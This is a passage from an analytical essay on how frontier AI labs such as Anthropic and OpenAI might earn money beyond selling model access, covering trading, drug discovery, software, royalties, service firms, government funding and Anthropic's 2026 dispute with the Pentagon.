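Researchers disagree about how much data limits progress. In their review of the evidence, Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They also cite Ho and colleagues, who found that most algorithmic progress lets a model do more with the data it has, which would make a data shortage less likely. Almost nothing is public about what labs spend on data, and there are no figures on how much of their progress depends on customers.

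Labs are finding other sources of training data. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude increasingly generates and processes this data. The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it overtook the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock-based pay. Customer prices include a profit margin, so these figures overstate what the usage cost Anthropic, but the company is now a heavy user of its own product.

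A lab's own use of its AI produces good data on the narrow capabilities of programming and AI research, but much less on how a hospital schedules operations or how an insurer handles a disputed claim. The lab could pay specialists to write problems from these other fields, and data suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI exist for this purpose. Getting the problems from customers is a better bargain, because customers pay the lab.

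However, a lab that sells access to its models does not necessarily get the data. Cursor, a programming tool that runs on the labs' models, can record which code changes its users prefer and train its own models on those choices. Some customers also object when a lab keeps their data. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, lists data retention with the Claude Fable model among Anthropic's problems in the third quarter.

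### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they will do

Both companies say they will keep selling. Anthropic states in its prospectus that revenue from customers who pay by usage will remain "the substantial majority" of its total "for the foreseeable future", as Financial Express reported. Anthropic can face lawsuits if its prospectus misleads investors, so the statement carries more weight than a remark in an interview. But "foreseeable" is undated, and the statement covers only the share of revenue that comes from usage. It would still be true if Anthropic kept its best model for itself and sold weaker ones by the token. In the amended filing, Anthropic also tells investors that compute spent on internal use continuously accelerates its development, so they have had notice that it may devote more compute to internal use.

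Anthropic's sales figures are better evidence than its stated intentions. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak. If Anthropic withheld its new models for six months, as the fictional lab in *AI 2027* does, it would have only models at least six months old to sell. Models that old now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue. The loss would be smaller than that implies, because many customers who switched to a new model would have kept paying for the old one if nothing newer had been available.

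Figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, suggest that many customers pay for quality. Open-weight models handled more than half of the platform's text traffic in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. A lab that sold only older models would compete much more directly with cheap open-weight models.

OpenAI has put its position in moral terms. In a July interview that Big Technology quoted, Altman rejected the idea of hoarding the best models and said that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". He repeated the warning in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* rejects a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability.

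These statements would make a reversal embarrassing, but they do not oblige OpenAI to sell any particular model by any particular date. They also suit its present interests. OpenAI needs revenue to attract investors, and Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* reported that it was one of several companies that signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-source AI. Altman may well mean what he says, but he said it while OpenAI could not pay its bills without customers, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if it no longer needed them.

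## The case that labs will sell what their models produce instead of access

A lab that sold its best model's output instead of access could earn money from the model without giving rivals a research tool. Buyers would get a drug or a finished program, or take the other side of a trade, without using the model themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made deals that suggest a move toward selling output, though most are small or have unpublished terms.

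### Why an advantage can shrink when more firms share it

A former trader who used mathematical models made the case that labs will sell what their models produce instead of access in a 2026 online essay about how labs might become profitable. The argument starts from how trading works.

Suppose bitcoin costs 1 percent more on one exchange than on another, and $100 million of it changes hands there each year. If only one trader knows about the gap, they can buy on the cheaper exchange, sell on the other and make $1 million a year. If a second trader finds out, the two compete for the same trades, and their orders narrow the gap. If it shrinks to half a percent, they earn $500,000 in total, or $250,000 each. As more traders join, the total falls towards zero.

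A lab whose model finds such gaps would also earn more by trading on them itself than by renting the model to 50 trading firms. Together, those firms would make less than one firm using the model alone, and the lab would receive only part of that in fees.

Most businesses do not work like this. When two hospitals use the same model to schedule operations, neither makes the other's schedule worse, so the lab can charge both. The former trader accepted this and claimed only that some very profitable businesses are enough like trading that a lab would prefer exclusive use.

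The gain also depends on what everyone else's models can do, because exclusive use earns extra money only on trades that the next-best model would miss. The former trader estimated that open models were about six months behind. Meanwhile, a lab could keep selling its second-best model, or a version without the abilities that matter most for trading.

### Trading

Trading would probably bring in money soonest. The former trader thought a lab could set up a trading business in under a year and make at least $1 billion from it after paying for staff and compute. Labs already employ many former traders. Safe Superintelligence, the lab founded by Ilya Sutskever, is rumoured to trade with its own models. When a reader asked for a source, the former trader could only cite a social media post and say they had heard the claim many times.

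AI models have not yet shown that they can trade well. In Alpha Arena, four contests run by the startup Nof1, eight leading models each got $10,000 per contest to trade US technology stocks for two weeks. They made a profit in six of 32 results and together lost about a third of their money, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. They also behaved very differently under identical instructions. In one contest, Grok placed 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418.

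The contest results are weak evidence against a trading firm inside a lab. The models had no experienced traders to set limits for them, and newer models may do better. Nof1's founder argued that a model needs elaborate supporting software and a data platform to have any chance. The former trader likewise didn't expect a lab to let a model trade on its own. A model might instead read company reports faster than a person can, or trade in markets too small to justify a trader's salary.

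One example was a group of 100 markets in Chile, each with $10,000 of trading a day. If a model made 1 percent on all that trading, the lab would earn about $2.5 million a year. A trading firm wouldn't assign staff to those markets, but a lab could trade in them using a few dollars' worth of compute. To make $100 billion, the lab would need some 40,000 such groups.

The size of the whole trading industry also limits how much a lab could earn from trading. The former trader estimated the industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year, with some firms making as much as $50 billion. Both figures look high. Jane Street took in $39.6 billion in 2025, a Wall Street record according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities each took in a little over $12 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street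 outpaces rivals with record $40bn trading haul* (2026). All non-bank trading firms together had revenue of $114 billion, after a 45 percent rise in a single year, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). The total would have to include bank trading desks or hedge funds to reach $200 billion.

Anthropic's compute commitments average about $105 billion a year until the end of 2030. To meet them from trading alone, it would need about nine-tenths of the revenue that all non-bank trading firms made in 2025, before paying any staff. About $213.8 billion of the total commitments depends on conditions such as financing or regulatory approval, or comes with a right to terminate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Even if all of that fell due before 2031 and Anthropic paid none of it, the rest would average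 $55 billion a year, well above Jane Street's record.

Renaissance Technologies, the investment firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, shows both the attraction of trading and its limit. Renaissance opened its Medallion fund in 1988 with money from outside investors. It stopped accepting new ones in 1993 and had bought out nearly all the existing ones by 2005, leaving the fund to its staff. The strategies worked only up to a certain size, because large orders move prices against the trader, so outside money took up room that the staff could have used for their own.

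A trading advantage freed Renaissance from outside investors, but the firm kept its Medallion fund to roughly $10 billion and paid out the profits because it could not reinvest them at the same rate. A lab that earned 100% a year on a fund that size would make $10 billion a year, less than a quarter of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. A lab with much better models could trade in more markets than Renaissance did, so its maximum profit might be several times higher, but its own trades would still use up the opportunities it found.

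Labs also lack some of what trading firms know. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the startup Thinking Machines Lab tested models on six routine decisions, such as whether a news article matters to an investor. The best frontier model got 78.2 percent right. An open-weight model trained on the judgements of Bridgewater's investors got 84.7 percent and cost about a fourteenth as much to run, according to The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*. Both companies have something to sell and ran the test themselves, but the result suggests that a trading firm with good private data and a free model can sometimes beat a lab that has a better model but lacks the data.

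A lab can work with a trading firm instead of trading itself. TMTPost reported in August that Anthropic is developing an AI risk analyst with the hedge fund Millennium (*千亿美元级对冲基金入局AI*). Anthropic supplies the tool, and Millennium does the trading. So far, nobody has shown that Anthropic trades on its own account.

### Drug discovery

A company can patent a drug, unlike a trading strategy, so rivals whose models catch up six months later still cannot sell the same drug. A short lead in AI could therefore produce many years of income, and the lab would have a strong reason to use its best model before anyone else could search for the same molecules.

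Income from drugs would arrive very late, because a new drug commonly takes about a decade to get from discovery to approval. Most candidates also fail in trials. AI can speed up the search for candidates, but doctors still have to test them on patients and wait for the results. Anthropic's cash would last roughly two years without customers. A lab that stopped selling access in order to develop drugs would run out of money long before it had a drug to sell, unless investors or a parent company funded it in the meantime.

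Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet subsidiary that grew out of Google DeepMind, is developing its own drug candidates. If one succeeds, Isomorphic can earn money from the drug itself, but it has to pay for testing and getting approval.

Anthropic made its best-known move into this field in April 2026, when it bought the startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push* that it paid in shares for fewer than ten people, most of whom had done computational biology at the drug company Genentech. That is at least $40 million per person, so Anthropic clearly values their expertise. But Muppidi and Palazzolo report in *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* that the team joined a group that develops tools for the biotech industry. The purchase fits a plan to sell drug companies better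 access to its models at least as well as it fits a plan to compete with them.

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, collected 61 public documents, mostly dated between January 2025 and early October 2026, to see how OpenAI and Anthropic might earn money beyond selling access. He found no drug candidate, medicine sales or outside royalty connected with the acquisition.

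A lab could avoid paying for trials by taking a royalty from a drug company. It would be paid for passing milestones along the way but would get a smaller share of the final sales. If a drug sold $10 billion a year, which very few ever do, a 5 percent royalty would earn the lab $500 million a year. The lab would need about 200 drugs that successful to cover Anthropic's compute commitments.

### The lab's own software

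Software is the easiest output for labs to sell, because they already know how to make it and it needs no clinical trials or factories. Anthropic launched its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. About a year later, the tool's market share was roughly equal to that of each of its two main rivals, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026).

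Claude Code only partly supports the case for output sales. Peterson counts coding assistants as access when people pay by subscription or by usage, because the customer is paying to use the model. A true output sale would be a finished program that the lab wrote with a model nobody else could use. For example, businesses still run many old programs written in COBOL, a language from around 1960, and a lab could charge to translate them without giving the owners access to its best model.

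Kantrowitz argued that competition between similar models shifts profit from selling access to selling finished products. If so, labs have another reason to move into software. Brookings cites the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who expects applications to become "the margin layer" of the industry.

That profit may not last either. Cheaper software development lets a lab replace a software company, but it also lets that company's customers write their own software. A lab with an exclusive model could charge high prices for programs that weaker models cannot produce. Once those models caught up, the lab would have to compete as established software companies already do, on service, reliability and how hard it is for customers to switch.

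### Royalties and payment by result

In January 2026, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, proposed licensing, intellectual-property agreements and payment by result for scientific work. Under payment by result, a customer would pay for a discovery that worked, however many tokens the model used to make it. A lab could then earn far more from a valuable discovery than from a usage fee.

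OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, produced the best example of an AI-assisted scientific product. GPT-5 proposed experiments for making proteins, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them. The partners reported a 40 percent cut in production costs for one protein system, and Ginkgo began selling a product based on the work. The product needed no drug approval and came to market quickly. But neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI receives a share of the sales, so we can't tell from this example whether a lab can earn royalties.

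To charge by result, a lab would have to agree with its customer on how much of the result came from the model. That is easier for a defined task, such as resolving a customer complaint, than for a drug that hundreds of people worked on. A bigger difficulty is that a drug company has little reason to give up 5 percent of its sales if it can pay a rival lab by the token. A lab could demand a royalty only for a model clearly better than anything on sale, and it would probably have to withhold that model from the open market to keep collecting the royalty.

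### Stakes in service firms

A lab can also own part of a business that uses its models. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting and IT service companies. In May 2026, it announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate business under its control that installs AI systems for customers and redesigns their work around them. Such firms can charge clients within months because they sell services that companies already buy.

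The table gives the main arrangements in Peterson's inventory and what outsiders still do not know about them.

| Arrangement | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Ginkgo's product, developed with GPT-5 | Ginkgo sells it | Whether OpenAI receives anything |
| Thrive Holdings | OpenAI owns a stake | The size of the stake and OpenAI's share of profits |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | OpenAI owns a majority | What OpenAI keeps after paying outside investors |
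| Anthropic's services company with Blackstone and others | Press reports of a minority stake and a commitment of about $300 million | Anthropic's exact share and rights |
| OpenAI's planned venture with SoftBank in Japan | The partners own half each | OpenAI's returns |

No lab's profit from these arrangements has been published. Among OpenAI's sources of income beyond access, Peterson found a sales figure only for advertising, where a pilot reached an annual rate of more than $100 million in under six weeks. Labs may still earn money from the other arrangements, because companies often keep royalty terms private and Peterson did not search specifically for ordinary customer agreements, some of which might include royalties.

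The terms of the Deployment Company suggest that this route may tie a lab more closely to investors. Axios reported that outside investors would get a minimum return of 17.5 percent, and an earlier report described a guarantee from OpenAI. If the business does badly, OpenAI may have to pay those investors from other funds.

Even a very successful service firm would generate little cash compared with what a lab spends. Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting companies, took in $69.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and had $10.9 billion in cash left after running the business and buying equipment. That would pay for about a tenth of Anthropic's average annual compute commitments. On Peterson's main assumptions, it is also about 3 percent of the yearly cash flow that either lab would eventually need to justify its valuation from the first half of 2026.

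Service companies also keep less of each dollar of sales as cash than software companies do. The consulting firm Accenture kept about 16 cents, while ServiceNow, which sells software subscriptions, kept about 35. AI could raise Accenture's figure by replacing consultants, but competitors with similar models would then cut their prices. A lab that moves from selling access to selling completed work may receive more from each customer but keep a smaller share of it.

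### Who keeps the gain

The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that inventors often earn less from an invention than the companies that can make and sell it. Peterson applies this to AI labs. A model may design a better material, but another company owns the factory, employs the sales staff and has the buyers' trust. If the lab needs that company more than the company needs the lab, the company will get most of the profit.

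The bargaining power between a lab and a manufacturer depends on which is easier to replace. If five labs can design a material and only one firm can manufacture it, the manufacturer can make the labs bid against each other. A single lab with a far better model could do the same to the manufacturers. Automated AI research would therefore give a lab more bargaining power only if it put that lab far ahead of the others. If several labs improved together, their bargaining power would stay the same even though their models were better.

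Partners can also replace the AI lab's models with their own. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, stopped using OpenAI's models in early 2025 and developed its own. It said OpenAI's broad aims did not match its need for models built around a particular robot. Ginkgo, by contrast, could keep its laboratory separate from the model because GPT-5 only had to propose experiments that the laboratory could run. Where the model and the product have to change together, as in robotics, the product's maker has a reason to develop the AI itself, and the AI lab then loses both the fee and any chance of a royalty.

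### Competing with one's own customers

Every product a lab makes for itself puts it in competition with someone who buys access. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. That clearly covers rival models, but the wording could also cover a customer's coding tool or legal application once Anthropic sells one too. When Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work in February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell information services to those professions, fell sharply.

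Anthropic has already cut off several companies' access to Claude. In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI was about to buy, and later OpenAI itself. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. All three were rival labs or about to join one, so these decisions don't show that Anthropic would cut off an ordinary customer, though they do show other software companies how quickly they could lose a supplier.

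Brookings argues that most such companies could switch to another lab or an open-weight model. One venture capitalist estimated an "80% chance" that a startup seeking money from his firm used a Chinese open-source model. The ability to switch protects these customers and makes it riskier for a lab to compete with them, because the lab may lose their business without stopping their product.

A lab could easily lose more by driving away a customer than it gains from a new product. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, and five customers supplied about a quarter of it, an average of nearly $1.7 billion each. If a new product drove one of them away, Anthropic would lose more revenue than the $1 billion a year that the former trader expected a lab to make from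 trading at first.

Drug companies would face the same conflict. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* reports that Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie already use Claude. If Anthropic began developing its own drugs, these companies would have good reason to stop entering their unpublished research into Claude. Anthropic would then lose their fees and some of the expert feedback it needs to make its models useful in medicine.

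Competition law is less likely to stop a lab. According to Brookings, current US antitrust law would probably not prevent this, since even a monopolist may often refuse to supply a competitor. Brookings recommends a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers but doubts that Congress will pass one. For now, customers who fear competition from their supplier can protect themselves mainly by leaving.

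### Which kind of dependence would end

A lab that sold outputs would not have to release its best model, but it would generally still need customers to buy the drug, the program or the consulting work. A health insurer that refuses to pay for a medicine can hurt a lab as much as a bank that cancels its subscription.

Trading comes closest to needing no customers. The people on the other side of a trade don't need to like the lab or know that it exists, and they can't organise a boycott. But the lab still needs capital, and exchanges and brokers willing to deal with it. Drug development would make the lab more dependent on investors for a decade before making it less dependent.

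A lab doesn't have to replace all its income from access, because it can keep selling older models. But models less than six months old bring in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. At the third quarter's pace, holding each new model back for six months would put about $54 billion a year at risk. If customers settled for older models and half of that revenue stayed, sales of model output would still have to bring in $27 billion a year to make up the rest. That is more than Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading together took in during 2025.

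## The case that governments will pay in place of customers

A government might pay for AI research without wanting the lab to sell anything. If AI that improves AI also led to better cyberweapons, codebreaking or missile defence, a country might care more about having it before its rivals than about what it would earn from sales. Each sale would also raise the risk that a rival got the model. Such a government could pay the lab's bills and ask it to keep the model off the market, and the lab would lose no income by agreeing.

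The interviews by Field and colleagues are consistent with this outcome. Participants who predicted that labs would keep research-capable models internal generally meant that the public and businesses would not get them, but they did not necessarily rule out access for government agencies. Some may have been picturing a lab with a government as its one very large customer.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a state project

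Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build AI more capable than people. He argued that a startup could not protect such a model from foreign spies and should not control the military power it would bring. He thought the arrangement might resemble the US military's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government.

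The US government has since moved some way in this direction. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AI as capable as people through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In October 2026 President Donald Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the US effort in AI (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*).

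Most of the money so far has come from investors rather than government budgets. Private companies and an Abu Dhabi state fund promised up to $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, which Trump announced at the White House in January 2025. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since its dates have not passed, but it would require much more public money than any lab has received so far.

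### Contracts and research agreements

The US government pays labs mainly by buying services from them. In July 2025 the Department of Defense chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each award was capped at $200 million, about 2 percent of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's award ran for two years, so at that rate of spending even the full amount would have covered well under 1 percent of its compute bill over those two years.

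A ceiling is also only the most an agency may spend. The Army has since signed ten-year agreements worth up to $10 billion with the software company Palantir and up to $20 billion with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons. Anduril's president said of his company's deal that "there's no money attached to it", according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). Anduril gets paid only when the military places an order.

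Palantir's actual sales are a better guide to what a successful government supplier can earn. Its US government revenue reached $809 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 90 percent from a year earlier. Anthropic took in about 20 times that amount in the following quarter.

Civilian agencies pay labs even less, at least for now. Business Today reports that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude, by Anthropic's count. Until the end of October 2026, eligible federal agencies could get it for $1 per user. Under a new agreement, they get 40 percent off usage prices with no minimum spend. Anthropic estimates that the discount could save the government $1 billion, which implies that agencies would pay about $1.5 billion for $2.5 billion of usage. Even if they spent it all in one year, that would be less than 2 percent of Anthropic's October run rate.

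Spending will probably rise from this low base. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* found significant growth in federal AI contracts. But these contracts are still sales of access, so a lab that wins more of them has gained a customer and still has a reason to sell its best model, though perhaps in a version for government use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military.

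Research agreements come closer to the arrangement Aschenbrenner described, because the government and the AI lab work on science together. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to deploy its models at the US national laboratories, which do nuclear weapons work and civilian science. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data for AI research. The next month, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part.

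Genesis gives AI labs access to data and scientists more than it gives them cash. The Department of Energy announced over $320 million of related investments in December 2025, much of it for projects led by its own laboratories. Peterson treats OpenAI's agreement with the national laboratories as an example of demand for the company's models, so this too may be ordinary income from selling access to models.

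### Shares, guarantees and public computers

A government can also buy part of a company. The usual precedent is the chipmaker Intel, which sold the US government 9.9 percent of its shares in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, most of which the government had already promised it in grants. The government has announced 43 deals involving shares or the right to buy them since the start of Trump's second term, worth around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Most are in chips, minerals and quantum computing, and none is with a frontier lab.

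The whole $30 billion would pay for less than four months of Anthropic's average compute commitments. But Washington has a financial reason to make more such deals, since its Intel shares had risen in value to roughly $41 billion by October 2026. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump told *TIME* he "might" take stakes in those two companies too.

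A government stake helps a lab pay its bills only if the government buys it. According to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), OpenAI discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September, the government would pay about $70 billion for those shares. If OpenAI gave them away, it would get political goodwill but no cash.

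Under a loan guarantee, the government repays lenders only if the borrower cannot, so the lenders charge less interest. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that a federal "backstop" could help finance the industry's chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, answered that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Friar withdrew the word within hours, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

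A government loan guarantee could be very valuable to a lab without a credit rating. If it cut the interest rate on $100 billion of loans by three percentage points, OpenAI would save $3 billion a year. But OpenAI would still need customers or new investors to repay the $100 billion. The guarantee would postpone the need for income and pass some of the risk to taxpayers.

Governments can also build the computers themselves. The European Union plans to put €20 billion into a few "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and the United States has a smaller programme that gives academic researchers computing time. Such programmes mainly serve universities and startups that cannot afford their own machines. If a government lent a frontier lab enough chips to train its models, the lab could do without much of its outside income, but the government could switch the machines off.

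### Gulf funds and Chinese state finance

Governments in the Persian Gulf have put money into American labs through sovereign wealth funds, which invest national savings, often from oil and gas. Abu Dhabi's MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026. In a 2025 memo that *Wired* obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the Middle East could supply $100 billion or more. He was uneasy about enriching authoritarian governments but thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without the money.

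These funds mostly behave like other investors. They expect their shares to gain value, and a lab without customers would have to convince them, too, that this will happen. Some also want data centres or advanced chips for their own countries. A Gulf government might accept early access to a model as part of its return, but the US government would probably object if a lab withheld the model from Americans and shared it with Abu Dhabi.

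In China, state money reaches AI companies through investment funds, banks and city governments. The central government set up a 60-billion-yuan (about $8 billion) AI fund in January 2025, and the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years. The bank's financing comes to about $28 billion a year for the whole industry, from chips to applications, and companies must repay any loans. City funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu have invested in Zhipu, which develops the GLM models.

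The Chinese example counts against the idea that state money leads to secrecy. Zhipu took public money and still published many of its models for anyone to download. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, also publishes its models, though it started with money from its founder's hedge fund. Beijing might change its mind about publication if a model could do AI research on its own, but so far it has financed companies that give their models away.

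### How much a state would have to spend

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme show how much the United States has spent on technology it considered urgent. Deborah Stine compared the two for the Congressional Research Service in 2009 and found that each took about 0.4 percent of national output in its most expensive year. The same share of today's roughly $32 trillion US economy would be almost $130 billion.

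The table uses this measure for the two labs' bills. OpenAI's planned spending in 2027 is its expected revenue plus the cash it expects to burn.

| | Billions of dollars a year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year, scaled to today's economy | 128 | 0.40% |
| Anthropic's research and internal compute, at the rate of early 2026 | 12 | 0.04% |
| Anthropic's compute commitments, average to the end of 2030 | 105 | 0.33% |
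| OpenAI's planned spending in 2027 | 145 | 0.45% |

Paying both labs' bills would cost the government about $250 billion a year. As a share of the economy, that is roughly twice what Apollo cost at its peak. It is also nearly a quarter of the Pentagon's $1.1 trillion base budget request for 2027. The country could afford it, but Congress would have to treat AI as more urgent than the race to the Moon.

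A government that wanted only the research could pay much less, because it would not have to buy the chips that serve customers. If the United States had spent the same share of its output as it did at Apollo's peak, it could have paid for ten labs with research bills the size of Anthropic's in early 2026. Anthropic's research bill has since grown, and the government might also have to pay for the machines Anthropic had reserved for customers.

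The Manhattan Project and Apollo are less encouraging precedents for a lab's investors. The chemical company Du Pont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. A government could keep a lab running for decades on such terms without giving it the profits that shareholders paid for. Government funding might also fall before a lab's commitments end. Apollo's budget began falling years before the last Moon landing, and Anthropic has compute contracts that run to 2036.

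### A customer who can coerce

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest example of what a lab risks when it relies on a government. The company had supplied models to classified US networks since June 2024 and was, by its own account, the first frontier lab to do so. Its contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier decide which military uses to allow, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains.

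When the talks broke down in February 2026, an ordinary customer would have bought from someone else. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology. That 1950 law lets a president require companies to put government orders first. On 27 February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Until then, the government had used that label only for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

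The supply chain risk label also threatened Anthropic's private business. Hegseth claimed that the Pentagon would stop contracting with any company that did any business with Anthropic. The law firm Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the statute covers only products and services bound for the Pentagon, but the firm could not rule out threats against companies that kept buying Claude for other work. The Pentagon contract Anthropic stood to lose was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic puts the lost business at billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has assessed that figure.

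Two courts have reached different results because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply risk under two separate laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she noted that days before Hegseth called Anthropic a threat, he had planned to compel it to supply its technology, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

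On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". The majority found that, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would block other tasks. Other agencies may still buy Claude, which made the civilian agreement in October possible.

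Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, just after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, repeated on television that the company was "definitely" a risk because of its terms of service (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

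Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because almost all its money came from elsewhere. Its revenue kept growing throughout the dispute, and its share sale was the largest on record. A lab that depended on government money would not have faced the demands of thousands of customers, but it would have had to accept the Pentagon's new terms or shut down.

The government had a weakness too, because it could not replace Claude quickly. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and in September it was still moving classified work to other suppliers. A lab well ahead of its competitors could bargain harder than Anthropic did, but a government would also have the strongest reason to compel that lab.

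Labs that stay on good terms with the government accept conditions too. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", based on records that *The Intercept* obtained by suing the government. Civilian agencies must require language models to be truthful and politically neutral, and can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a breach, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Private customers also set conditions, but they rarely write the laws that the lab must follow.

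### Why a government might not pay

Public budgets move slowly compared with AI. In late November 2026 the US government was running on a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December, and one analyst expected the annual defence budget to slip into early 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The administration had hoped a separate bill would provide another $350 billion for defence, including nearly $54 billion for autonomous warfare, but analysts gave it little chance after Democrats won both houses of Congress. A lab would be taking a large risk if it gave up its customers for a programme that one election could end.

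The president can move faster alone. The administration bought its stakes in Intel and other companies without asking Congress, but it had to use money from existing programmes. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the new Congress to investigate those deals in 2027, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

Current US policy also gives the government little reason to pay more. Investors and private customers cover the cost of frontier research, while civilian agencies get the resulting models at a 40 percent discount. This bargain would last only as long as labs kept selling. If the leading lab stopped, officials would have to decide whether to fund it, and they might find it cheaper to insist that it start selling again.

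Governments might have other reasons to insist that labs share their best models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models and exports of American AI to allied countries, and a lab that kept its best model to itself would do little for either aim. A government worried about one company's power might also prefer several labs to have the same technology, even if that made the technology harder to protect.

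A government that wants secrecy still does not have to replace the lab's income. Under the Defense Production Act, it could put its own orders first and pay only for those, leaving the lab to find the rest of the money. It could also take control without buying anything. In 2025, as a condition of approving U.S. Steel's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" that lets it veto some of U.S. Steel's decisions. It paid nothing for the share.

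## Whether better algorithms can replace bought computing power

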